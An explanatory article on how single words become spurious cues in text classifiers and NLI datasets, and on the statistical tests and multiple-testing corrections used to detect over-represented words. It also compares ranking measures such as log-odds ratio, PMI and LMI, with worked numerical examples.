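# Over-represented words as cues in text classifiers, and when they reveal shortcut learning

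## What word cues and shortcuts are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and they can pick up single words that correlate with a class but have little to do with it. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of "Spielberg". Many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews, so his name correlates with praise. When Wang and Culotta trained a simple classifier on sentences from film reviews, it gave his name a strong positive weight, along with words like "masterpiece". It gave "Seagal", for the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, a negative weight, along with "boring".

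A classifier that treats Spielberg's name as a sign of a positive review can go unnoticed while his films keep getting good reviews, because the name helps it label them correctly. If he makes a bad film, the classifier may label hostile reviews of it as positive because they mention him.

A word of this kind is a cue, meaning a feature of the input that carries information about the class in a given dataset. The term is neutral, so it also covers "masterpiece", which most people would want a classifier to use. Researchers are still working on how to tell words like "masterpiece" from words like "Spielberg". In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) included actors' names among the cues they tried to stop a classifier from using.

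### How a text classifier works

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual way to build a classifier. People label each document in a training set by hand with its correct class, and a learning algorithm uses these examples to produce a rule that assigns classes to new documents. Many classifiers also return a probability for every class, such as 90 percent positive and 10 percent negative for a review. These probabilities matter when studying cues because a word can change them without changing the predicted class.

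Ordinary training adjusts the rule to minimise its average error over the training examples. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that this procedure cannot separate regularities that belong to the task from those that merely happen to hold in the collection. For example, a favourable review of a Spielberg film is labelled only "positive", with nothing to indicate that the label is due to the adjectives rather than the director's name.

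The simplest models use a bag of words, which lists each word in a text and how many times it occurs, but not the word order. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a short, enthusiastic film review in which "it" occurs six times, "I" five times, and "love" and "recommend" once each. Each occurrence of a word is a token, so the review contains six tokens of "it". A linear classifier for two classes has one weight for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies each weight by the word's count, adds up the results and picks the class from the total.

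This makes the role of any one word easy to inspect. Removing one "Spielberg" from a review lowers the total by exactly that word's weight, whatever else the review contains. The same property is a weakness because "like" adds the same amount in "I really like this movie" and "I didn't like this movie". A common remedy is to add a prefix to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "like" after "didn't" becomes a separate vocabulary item with its own weight. This helps with negation but not with sarcasm, comparison or other aspects of grammar.

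A fine-tuned language model takes context into account from the start. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model of that name in two stages. The first, pre-training, used about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, masked most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. For the second stage, fine-tuning, they added an output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into scores for the classes. They then continued training all the model's parameters (110 million in the smaller version) on labelled examples. The model can take a pair of sentences as one sequence with a marker between them.

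*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) keeps BERT's basic design but changes the training. It uses over 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, trains for longer with larger batches, and drops the task of predicting whether one passage follows another.

Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still test methods on them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned both in *UNMASK*, which presents a system for finding shortcuts automatically. One reason is probably that the models are quick to fine-tune, since a study of cues may have to train the same model many times on altered data. Devlin and colleagues report that their results can be reproduced from the pre-trained model in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

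A trained model relies on a cue when the cue's presence changes the model's output. In a model like BERT, the word "Spielberg" has no single weight to look up, and its effect depends on the rest of the text. Showing reliance on it therefore requires changing the text and checking whether the output changes.

### Natural language inference

Film reviews are easy to picture, but much of the evidence about word cues comes from another task, natural language inference (NLI). A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their workers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses:

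| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may or may not be puppies, and there may or may not be a stick. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

The result was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. Almost all its premises are photograph captions from an existing collection. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk read the captions without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other people each chose a label without being told the author's, and the label chosen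 by most of the five became the official one.

Captions describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI) to fill that gap. Its 433,000 pairs were collected in much the same way as SNLI's, but the premises come from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone conversations. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, while all ten appear in the test data, so MNLI can also test models on genres they weren't trained on.

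Natural language inference (NLI) suits the study of word cues because the label describes a relation between two sentences, so no single word in the hypothesis should determine it. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) call it surprising and problematic when a word like "cat" or "sleeping" strongly predicts the label.

Such signals are still likely because people wrote each hypothesis to fit a label that was already fixed. In SNLI the average worker went through roughly 75 captions, and anyone who has to invent that many false statements will fall into easy habits, such as negating part of the premise. For example, one MNLI worker contradicted the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" with "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later." Researchers use the term annotation artifact for a cue that entered a dataset through the way people wrote, selected or labelled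 its texts.

### Shortcut learning

Word cues are one instance of a wider pattern that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they describe failures of this kind in image recognition, language processing and game-playing. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use.

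They arrive at this by sorting rules according to which data each one works on. Many rules do not even fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A smaller set also succeeds on those new examples. Most benchmarks test exactly this, because their makers randomly split one collection into training and test data. This is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. Both shortcuts and the intended rule pass it. Telling them apart takes an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, so that the intended rule still works but the shortcut fails.

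In a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have separated the classes by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that shape was the intended property. The network used position, and it did no better than chance once the objects moved.

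A random split of film reviews has the same limitation. Spielberg's good reputation is present in both halves, so a classifier can score well on the test while relying heavily on his name. An o.o.d. test would need reviews of a Spielberg failure, and someone would have to decide that the director's name should not count. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the choice of intended solution is subjective, although people often have clear expectations about it.

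A shortcut can involve more than a single word. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, distinguish shortcuts based on the occurrence of a term, on style and on concepts. They describe beer reviews in which professional critics write formally and give low ratings, so a classifier could predict low ratings for any formally written review. Their example of a single-term shortcut is "Spielberg", and their own tests use "honestly", which should have no bearing on a rating. Single words are the easiest of these shortcuts to count, so the statistical tests for them are the most developed.

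### Over-representation, reliance and error

Geirhos and colleagues keep apart the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, the rule that a model ends up with, and the way that rule generalises. For a single word the distinction gives three questions:

- Is the word over-represented in a class?
- Does the trained model rely on the word?
- Is that reliance a mistake?

A word is over-represented in a class if a larger share of its occurrences falls there than a null hypothesis predicts. In SNLI, where the three classes are nearly equal in size, a simple null hypothesis is that the word has no link to the label, so its occurrences are spread about evenly over all three. The p-value is the probability of counts at least as uneven as the observed ones if the null hypothesis were true. Wasserstein and Lazar explain in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's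 guidance, that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true and does not measure how strong the link is.

A word can be over-represented without any model relying on it. "Never" is associated with the contradiction label in MNLI, but Ravuru and Srivastava observe that this alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on the word, since the count describes only the dataset. A model may rely on only some of the available cues, perhaps because the other words in a pair already determine its answer. Jurafsky and Martin note that some bag-of-words systems delete very frequent words such as "the" and "a" from every text. Such a system cannot rely on "the", however unevenly the word is distributed across the classes.

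A classifier can also be right to rely on a cue. Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier gave weight to both "masterpiece" and "Spielberg". They count "masterpiece" as a genuine cue because one would expect the word, other things being equal, to help determine the label. They then train a second classifier to decide whether other words are genuine cues. A link between cue and class that does not reflect what the task is about is usually called a spurious correlation.

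People disagree about what a task is about, though. Gardner and colleagues discuss the word "amazing", which most readers would group with "masterpiece". A competent speaker does not judge by the word alone, because it can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues grant that using "amazing" makes sense for sorting film reviews accurately, but they regard it as a misleading cue if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their argument seems right for tests of understanding but too strict for practical classifiers, where there is good reason to use a word that is reliable on the texts being classified.

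Even for "Spielberg", the answer depends on how the classifier is used. If it only sorts reviews with the same mix of films as its training data, relying on the name may not reduce its accuracy. But a cue can cause other problems. Wang and Culotta also discuss filters for toxic comments, where terms for certain ethnic groups can correlate with the toxic class because members of those groups are often the targets of harassment. A filter that relies on such a term may flag too many harmless comments about the group, and its overall accuracy on similar data may not reveal the problem.

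## Testing whether a word is over-represented in a class

Few words occur equally often in every class, even when they are unrelated to the label. If a word occurs six times in a dataset with three equally large classes, it will split evenly by chance, two per class, only about one time in eight. Before computing a p-value, the analyst has to decide what to count and what distribution to expect by chance.

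### What to count and what to expect

The analyst can count tokens or documents. A review that mentions "Spielberg" six times adds six to a token count but only one to a document count. Gardner and colleagues counted tokens in SNLI. They removed punctuation and split the text at spaces, so "dog" and "dogs" count as different words. A document count is safer for long texts, because the tests below assume that occurrences are independent, and six mentions in one review are not independent. The choice matters less for single sentences.

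In natural language inference, the result also depends on which sentences are counted. SNLI's premises are captions, each paired with one hypothesis for each of the three labels, so the words in the premises are spread almost evenly across the labels. Counting them along with the words in the hypotheses makes a skewed word look less skewed than it is.

The analyst also needs a null probability for each class, which is the chance that an occurrence of the word falls in that class under the null hypothesis. For document counts, this is usually the class's share of the documents. For token counts, the class's share of all tokens is better when the classes differ in text length.

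Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positive reviews averaging 40 words and 1,000 negative reviews averaging 60, so the positive class has 40,000 tokens and the negative class has 60,000. If "the" makes up 5 percent of the words in both classes, it occurs 2,000 times in positive reviews and 3,000 times in negative ones. With null probabilities of one half each, "the" would look like a very strong sign of a negative review, but only because negative reviews are longer. Null probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 correct for this because they match each class's share of the tokens.

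### The exact multinomial test

Suppose a word occurs n times, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ occurrences in three classes whose null probabilities are π₁, π₂ and π₃. If each occurrence lands in a class independently of the others, the probability of exactly these counts is

P = n! / (x₁! × x₂! × x₃!) × π₁^x₁ × π₂^x₂ × π₃^x₃

The powers give the probability of one particular sequence of classes, and the factorial fraction gives the number of sequences with the same counts. The same formula works for any number of classes.

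The p-value is the total probability, under the null hypothesis, of all outcomes at least as extreme as the observed counts. The exact multinomial test treats an outcome as at least as extreme if it is no more probable under the null hypothesis than the observed counts.

If a word occurs six times, always in the first of three equal classes, the split is 6, 0, 0, which has probability (1/3)⁶, or 1/729. Of the 28 possible splits, only 0, 6, 0 and 0, 0, 6 are equally improbable, and none is less probable, so the p-value is 3/729, or about 0.0041. With so few occurrences, moving just one to another class would raise the p-value to 39/729, or about 0.053, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

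The obvious way to run the test is to list every possible outcome. For three classes, there are 496 outcomes with 30 occurrences, but about 50 million with 10,000. *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests* (Resin, 2020) gives a faster method. Outcomes less extreme than the observed one all lie fairly close to the expected counts, so the algorithm works outwards from those counts, adds up the probabilities of the less extreme outcomes, and subtracts the total from one. With 100 occurrences and five categories, this took 0.59 milliseconds on average, compared with about 30 milliseconds for the full list. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of categories, but most text classifiers have few classes. For categories with equal probabilities, *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025) offers a faster way to calculate the exact distribution of chi-square, the statistic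 described next.

### Chi-square and G

Two older statistics avoid the list altogether. Both compare the observed count O in each class with the expected count E, which is n times the null probability. Pearson's chi-square is

X² = sum of (O − E)² / E

and the likelihood-ratio statistic is

G = 2 × sum of O × ln(O / E)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a class with no occurrences adds nothing to G. The statistic compares two explanations of the counts. One uses the null probabilities, and the other uses whatever probabilities fit the counts best, which are simply the observed shares. G is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that these explanations give to the data. For the counts 6, 0, 0, the best-fitting explanation puts every occurrence in the first class with certainty, so the data have probability 1. Under the null hypothesis they have probability 1/729. G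 is therefore 2 × ln 729, or about 13.2.

If the null hypothesis is true and n is large, both statistics approximately follow the chi-square distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of classes minus one, because the last count can be calculated from the others and the total. With three classes, the probability of a value above x is e^(−x/2).

In a second example with more data, a word occurs 30 times across three equal classes, so the expected count is 10 in each. The observed counts are 4, 6 and 20. Chi-square is (36 + 16 + 100) / 10, or 15.2, and G is about 14.3.

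| Counts | Exact p | Chi-square | p from chi-square | G | p from G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.0041 | 12.0 | 0.0025 | 13.2 | 0.0014 |
| 4, 6, 20 | 0.00096 | 15.2 | 0.00050 | 14.3 | 0.00080 |

Both approximations overstate the evidence. G is less accurate for the word with six occurrences, where its p-value is only a third of the exact one, and chi-square is for the word with 30.

Resin compared approximate and exact p-values on a million random cases with 100 occurrences and five categories. The chi-square approximation was accurate in most cases but tended to be too low when the p-value was below 0.1. The approximation for G was slightly too low on average. Errors usually grow when a category has a small expected count. In one case, a category had a null probability of 0.002, and the chi-square approximation gave a p-value of 0.0073 when the exact value was 0.0190. The same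 error can occur in a dataset with a very rare class, such as one kind of abuse among ordinary comments.

That case also shows that an exact p-value depends on how outcomes are ranked. The 0.0190 comes from ranking them by chi-square. Ranking them by G gives 0.0126, and ranking them by probability gives 0.0068. None of the three calculations uses an approximation, and they differ only in which outcomes they count as extreme. For equal classes, chi-square is better at detecting a word concentrated in few classes, and G is better at detecting one spread over many, such as a word that is rare in one class and common in all the others. An analyst should choose the ranking before seeing the results.

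### Testing one class with a z-statistic

Chi-square and G show that a word is unevenly distributed but not which class it favours. Gardner and colleagues tested one class at a time. Let p̂ be the share of the word's occurrences that fall in the class and p₀ the share that the null hypothesis predicts. Their statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The denominator is the standard error, which is the typical size of chance deviations from p₀. For the word with counts 4, 6 and 20, the third class's share is 2/3 and the predicted share is 1/3. The standard error is about 0.086, so z is about 3.87.

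The test is one-sided, so only a share above p₀ counts as evidence. Gardner and colleagues derive this from a simple model of how people write biased data, in which a writer discards some of the examples that pair a word with one label. This can only raise the share of the word's remaining examples that have the other label. An analyst who also wants to find words that are under-represented in a class needs a two-sided test.

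To turn z into a p-value, they treat the share as if it followed the normal distribution, or bell curve. A z of 3.87 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.00005. The exact calculation adds up the binomial probabilities (the multinomial formula for two outcomes, "in the class" and "elsewhere") of 20 or more occurrences out of 30, and gives about 0.00019. The normal curve understates the p-value by a factor of more than three, even though 30 occurrences satisfy the usual rule of thumb that n × p₀ × (1 − p₀) should be above 5. That rule helps prevent gross errors near the centre of the curve, but tests on words depend on its far end.

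### Comparing a word with all other words

The tests so far consider only where a word's own occurrences fall. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, usually start from a table that also includes every other word. The table below follows the layout in *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, a web page from UCREL, a research centre at Lancaster University. It covers the same 2,000 reviews as before, in which the word occurs 45 times.

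| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| All other words | 39,970 | 59,985 | 99,955 |
| All tokens | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |

The null hypothesis is that the word makes up the same share of the tokens in both classes. The expected counts are then 45 × 40,000 / 100,000 = 18 in positive reviews and 27 in negative reviews. UCREL computes G from the top row alone, which here gives about 13.0. With two classes there is one degree of freedom, for which UCREL lists a critical value of 10.83 at p = 0.001, so the difference is significant at that level.

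This is the same calculation as a G test on the word's own counts with token shares as null probabilities. Including the row for all other words would raise G by less than 0.01, because adding or removing 15 occurrences hardly changes a total of tens of thousands of tokens. The two set-ups therefore differ noticeably only for words such as "the" that make up a large share of the text.

An online tool from Lancaster University offers chi-square, G (under the name log-likelihood) and Fisher's exact test for such tables, and describes all three as common in corpus linguistics. G became popular in the field largely because of Dunning (1993). *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* argued that chi-square and z-statistics fail on rare words and that most words are rare. In English newswire, words that each occur less than once in 50,000 words make up 20 to 30 percent of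 the text. Dunning's examples of words seen fewer than five times in half a million words include "headache", "meat" and "winter".

The problem arises because both statistics rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for rare words. Suppose the null hypothesis predicts 0.1 occurrences of a word in a text of 100 words. The true probability of seeing the word at least once is 9.5 percent, but the normal approximation gives 0.22 percent, which makes a single occurrence look about 40 times as surprising as it is. If the expected number is 0.01, the approximation is too low by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰. No fixed correction works, because the error depends on how rare the word is.

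Dunning then tested pairs of adjacent words in 31,777 words of financial text from a Swiss bank. The tables are like the one above, with "followed by this second word" in place of the class. Of the 2,693 pairs, 2,682 were too rare for a valid chi-square test, and the other 11 all contained "the". Ranking by chi-square filled the top of the list with pairs that occurred only once, including the misspelling "sees posibilities". Ranking by G put "the swiss", "can be" and "previous year" first, and "mineral water" soon after.

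This is good evidence against chi-square in tables where an expected count is close to zero. It is weaker evidence for preferring G when the classes are similar in size, because the null probabilities are then moderate and expected counts are small only when the word occurs just a few times. In the example with the counts 6, 0, 0, G was further from the exact p-value than chi-square was. Dunning's argument applies more directly when one class is much smaller than the rest.

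Fisher's exact test avoids the choice between approximations. Pedersen (1996), in *Fishing for Exactness*, goes through Ronald Fisher's example of a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. The woman tastes eight cups, knows that four had the milk first, and has to pick out those four. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, and only one is correct, so a guesser gets all four with probability 1/70, or 0.014. A guesser gets at least three with probability 17/70, or 0.243. Pedersen takes three correct cups as a sign that she is not guessing, but that seems wrong, since about one guesser in four would do at least as well.

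For words, the cups become tokens. Suppose a word accounts for K of the N tokens in a dataset, and one class contains c tokens. If the word has no link to the class, those c tokens are like a random draw from all N. The probability that exactly k of them are the word is

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, c − k) / C(N, c)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The one-sided p-value is the sum of P(k) over the observed count and every higher one. For the word with 30 occurrences in positive reviews and 15 in negative ones, it is about 0.0003.

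Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque (2025), in *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*, use this test to compare one document with the rest of a collection. They call a word over-represented when its p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, and the same definition works for a class instead of a document. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the negative logarithm of the p-value is closely related to TF-IDF, a formula that search systems have long used to weight words.

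Approximations can give very different p-values from the exact test. Pedersen tested the words that come before "industry" in 1.4 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. "Utility industry" occurred once, where chance predicted 0.08 occurrences. The exact p-value was 0.072, while G gave 0.068 and chi-square gave 0.0007. G was close in this case, but it isn't always. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* compared G with Fisher's exact test on about 19 million pairs of English and French words from translated sentences, estimating what fraction of the pairs above a given score were there by chance. At most plausible cut-off scores, G gave too low an estimate, at worst about an eighth of the exact figure.

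People once considered Fisher's exact test too slow for large samples. In Moore's comparison it took 67 minutes, against 57 for the approximate G-test, and Moore concluded that there was no reason to settle for the approximation. Computers have become much faster since, so an exact test is a sensible default for any word with small expected counts.

### Testing thousands of words at once

A p-value of 0.01 is fairly strong evidence about a single word chosen in advance, but someone looking for cues tests the whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI. If none of them had any link to the labels, about 280 would still have p-values below 0.01 by chance.

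The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues divided 0.01 by 28,000, so a word needs a p-value below about 0.00000036. This keeps the probability of any false alarm across the whole vocabulary to at most 1 percent. In a one-sided z-test, z must then be at least about 4.96. The word with counts 4, 6 and 20 has a z of 3.87, so it fails, although it would pass a single test at the 0.01 threshold.

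Strictly, testing every word against all three labels takes 84,000 tests, not 28,000. Bonferroni thresholds are not very sensitive to the exact number of tests, so dividing the significance level by the larger number raises the required z only to about 5.17.

Rearranging the formula for z gives the share of its occurrences that a word must have in one class to be flagged:

p̂ = p₀ + z × √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

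The margin above p₀ that a word needs to count as over-represented is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so a word with 100 times as many occurrences needs a tenth of the margin.

| Occurrences of the word | Share needed in one of three equal classes |
|---|---|
| 30 | 76% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |

A rare word needs an extreme imbalance to be flagged, while a very common word needs only a few percentage points. Under the formula, a word that occurs 12 times cannot be flagged even if all 12 occurrences are in one class. The formula's normal approximation also makes it slightly too lenient for rare words. A word that occurs 30 times needs 23 occurrences in one class to be flagged by the formula, but 24 by the exact binomial calculation.

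Gardner and colleagues regard the falling threshold as an advantage over a fixed cut-off on the share, which is in effect what ranking by pointwise mutual information (PMI) applies when classes are balanced. A fixed cut-off misses common words with a slight but well-established skew, and it lets in words that occur only once and so have a share of 100 percent. But with a falling threshold, flagged words can differ in how skewed they are. A word flagged at 10,000 occurrences may be in the class 36 percent of the time instead of 33, which is very little help in classifying any one text.

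Bonferroni's correction is so strict that it misses real cues among the rarer words. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false alarm. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of false alarms among the results declared significant, where the proportion counts as zero if nothing is declared significant.

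Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The analyst chooses a rate q, such as 0.05, which sets a limit for each p-value. The limit is q/m for the smallest, 2q/m for the second smallest, and so on up to q for the largest. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that does not exceed its limit, and declares it and all smaller ones significant. These can include p-values that exceed their own limits, as long as a larger one is within its limit.

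They illustrate it with 15 comparisons from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05. Bonferroni's limit was 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and only three comparisons met it. The fourth smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for deaths in hospital. Its limit under the new procedure was 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.0133, so it passed. No larger p-value met its limit, so four results were significant.

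With a large vocabulary the difference can be much bigger. Suppose that 2,000 of SNLI's 28,000 words pass the procedure at q = 0.01. The limit for the word with the largest p-value among them is 2,000 × 0.01/28,000, or about 0.0007, which is 2,000 times Bonferroni's limit. The required z falls from 4.96 to about 3.19, and a word seen 30 times needs a share of about 61 percent instead of 76. The word with counts 4, 6 and 20 now passes, but the analyst can expect up to about 20 of the 2,000 words to be false alarms, without knowing which ones.

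Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Word counts are not fully independent, since words occur together in phrases, so the stated rate is only approximate for a vocabulary. Bonferroni's guarantee does not require independence.

The better correction depends on how the list will be used. Benjamini and Hochberg mention screening, such as testing many chemicals as possible drugs, where a few false leads are acceptable as long as they do not create too much follow-up work. Their procedure also suits a search for words to test on a trained classifier. Bonferroni is better for supporting a public claim that one particular word is skewed in a dataset.

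## Ranking words by the size and certainty of the difference

Thousands of words can pass a test for over-representation, so an analyst needs to rank them. Ranking by p-value works badly because a p-value depends both on how skewed a word is and on how often it occurs.

For two classes with the same number of tokens, chi-square is n × d², where n is the word's number of occurrences and d is the difference between the two classes' shares of those occurrences. A word that occurs 500 times and splits 60 to 40 percent has a chi-square of 500 × 0.2², or 20. A word that occurs 50,000 times and splits 51 to 49 percent also has a chi-square of 20. Their p-values are the same, but the rarer word raises the probability of the class it favors from 50 to 60 percent, while the more common word raises it only to 51 percent.

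In *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?*, Gries (2022) compares words in campaign speeches by Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The collection of Trump's speeches is nearly four times as large as Clinton's. "Hillaryclinton", from her web address, occurs 26 times in her speeches and never in his, while "about" occurs 579 times in hers and 1,386 times in his. The two words have almost the same G, 81.6 and 81.7, but their odds ratios are about 201.5 and 1.6. When Gries multiplied every count in another table by ten, G rose tenfold, from 622 to 6,222, while the log-odds ratio stayed at 7.32.

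A ranking therefore has to deal with the size of a difference, which statisticians call the effect size, and with the certainty that the difference is more than chance. Three invented words show how the common measures treat the two. Each of two classes has 100,000 tokens:

- Word A occurs 300 times in class 1 and 200 times in class 2.
- Word B occurs 3 times in class 1 and never in class 2.
- Word C occurs 5,100 times in class 1 and 4,900 times in class 2.

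In the formulas below, y₁ and y₂ are a word's counts in the two classes, and n₁ and n₂ are the classes' total token counts.

### Differences and ratios

The simplest measure is the difference of proportions:

y₁/n₁ − y₂/n₂

The difference of proportions is 0.001 for word A, 0.00003 for word B and 0.002 for word C, so it ranks the very common word C first. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found that it also favored common words in US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. They reduced words to their stems, so that "babi" covers "baby" and "babies", and looked for the stems that distinguished Democrats from Republicans. The measure picked up some of the known contrast, with Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women. But "to" dominated the Democratic list, which also contained "my", "and" and "for". "The" dominated the Republican list, which also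 contained "of", "not", "be" and "a".

These words rank highly because chance differences in proportions are largest for common words. If a word makes up 5 percent of the tokens in each class, the standard error of the difference is about 0.001 with 100,000 tokens per class. Chance alone can easily give such a word a difference as large as word A's.

Many analysts use a standard list to delete function words such as "the" and "to". Monroe and colleagues object that these words are a problem because they are frequent, not because they are function words. A standard list would remove "her", which almost certainly has political content in a debate on abortion, but leave "Senate", which was ranked as a Democratic word simply because senators say it a lot.

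The log-odds ratio compares the classes by division instead of subtraction. A word's odds in a class are its count divided by the count of all other tokens there, and the measure is

ln[y₁/(n₁ − y₁)] − ln[y₂/(n₂ − y₂)]

Without the logarithm, a word three times as common in class 1 would get about 3, and one three times as common in class 2 would get about 1/3. The logarithm turns these into about 1.1 and −1.1, which are equally far from zero. Word A gets 0.41, meaning its odds are about 1.5 times as high in class 1, and word C gets 0.04.

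Word B has an infinite log-odds ratio because it never occurs in class 2. Adding a small number to every count avoids this, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. Word B's log-odds ratio is about 5.7 if 0.01 is added and about 1.9 if 0.5 is added. Both values rank word B far above word A, even though word B occurs only three times.

In the Senate speeches, the odds of using "babi" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. When Monroe and colleagues gave infinite weight to words used by only one party, the top Democratic words included "bankruptci" and "ratifi", and the top Republican words included "Chines" and "40". Some of these words do relate to the debate. For example, a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from escaping fines through bankruptcy,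 but few people would say "bankruptcy" best sums up the Democratic position.

The usual remedy for chance differences in rare words is a minimum count. *ThaiTrees* (2026), which compares word use across four domains of Thai text, ranks words by log-odds ratio but includes only those with at least 10,000 occurrences on each side of the comparison. Chance has little effect on the ratio at counts that high, but few labelled datasets are large enough for such a minimum. Monroe and colleagues point out that with a minimum of 10 or 100, the top of the list fills with words that barely meet it.

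### PMI and LMI

Researchers who look for cues in labelled datasets have often used pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w, c) = ln[p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c))] = ln[p(c | w) / p(c)]

Here p(w, c) is the share of all tokens that are occurrences of word w in class c, and p(w) and p(c) are the shares of all tokens that belong to the word and to the class. The probability p(c | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in the class. PMI is zero when the word and the class are unrelated.

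In the example, 60 percent of word A's occurrences are in class 1, so its PMI with that class is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. Word B's PMI is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, and word C's is 0.02. With two equal classes, 0.69 is the highest possible PMI, and every word found only in class 1 has it, whether the word occurs three times or a thousand. With equal classes and no smoothing, ranking words by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by log-odds ratio, since both increase with p(c | w).

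PMI therefore shares the weakness for rare words. *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* (Role and Nadif, 2011) describes its very high scores for low-frequency pairs as a well-known problem. To deal with it, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) adds 100 to the raw counts. This would turn word A's counts into 400 and 300 and word B's into 103 and 100. Word A's PMI would fall from 0.18 to 0.13 and word B's from 0.69 to below 0.02, so word A would rank higher. The choice of 100 is a matter of judgement, though, and in a small dataset it would push the scores of real cues close to zero too.

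Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the joint frequency:

LMI(w, c) = p(w, c) × ln[p(c | w) / p(c)]

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, chose LMI to find phrases that are both frequent and strongly tied to a label. LMI with class 1, in millionths, is 273 for word A, 10 for word B and 505 for word C. This ranks word A well above word B, as most analysts would want, but it ranks word C above both, even though word C is split almost evenly between the classes.

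The reason is that G equals a word's LMI summed over all the classes and multiplied by 2N, where N is the total number of tokens and the null probabilities are the classes' token shares. Word C has an LMI of 505 in class 1 and −495 in class 2, which add up to 10. Word A has 273 and −223, which add up to 50. Ranking words by their LMI with one class leaves out the negative part, so a common word can rank high with hardly any skew. In the list that Schuster and colleagues made for false claims, "to be" ranked above "unable to", although only 50 percent of its occurrences were in false claims, compared with 88 percent for "unable to".

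### The z-score of the log-odds ratio

Monroe and colleagues proposed dividing the log-odds ratio by its standard error, so that a large but uncertain difference gets a low score. Their model treats every token in class 1 as a random draw from the vocabulary, with a fixed probability for each word, so the word counts follow a multinomial distribution with n₁ draws. Class 2 has its own set of probabilities. The multinomial test instead models how one word's occurrences are distributed over the classes. Monroe and colleagues modeled the words given the class because a senator's party plausibly affects the choice of words, rather than the reverse. This direction also fits SNLI, whose workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis.

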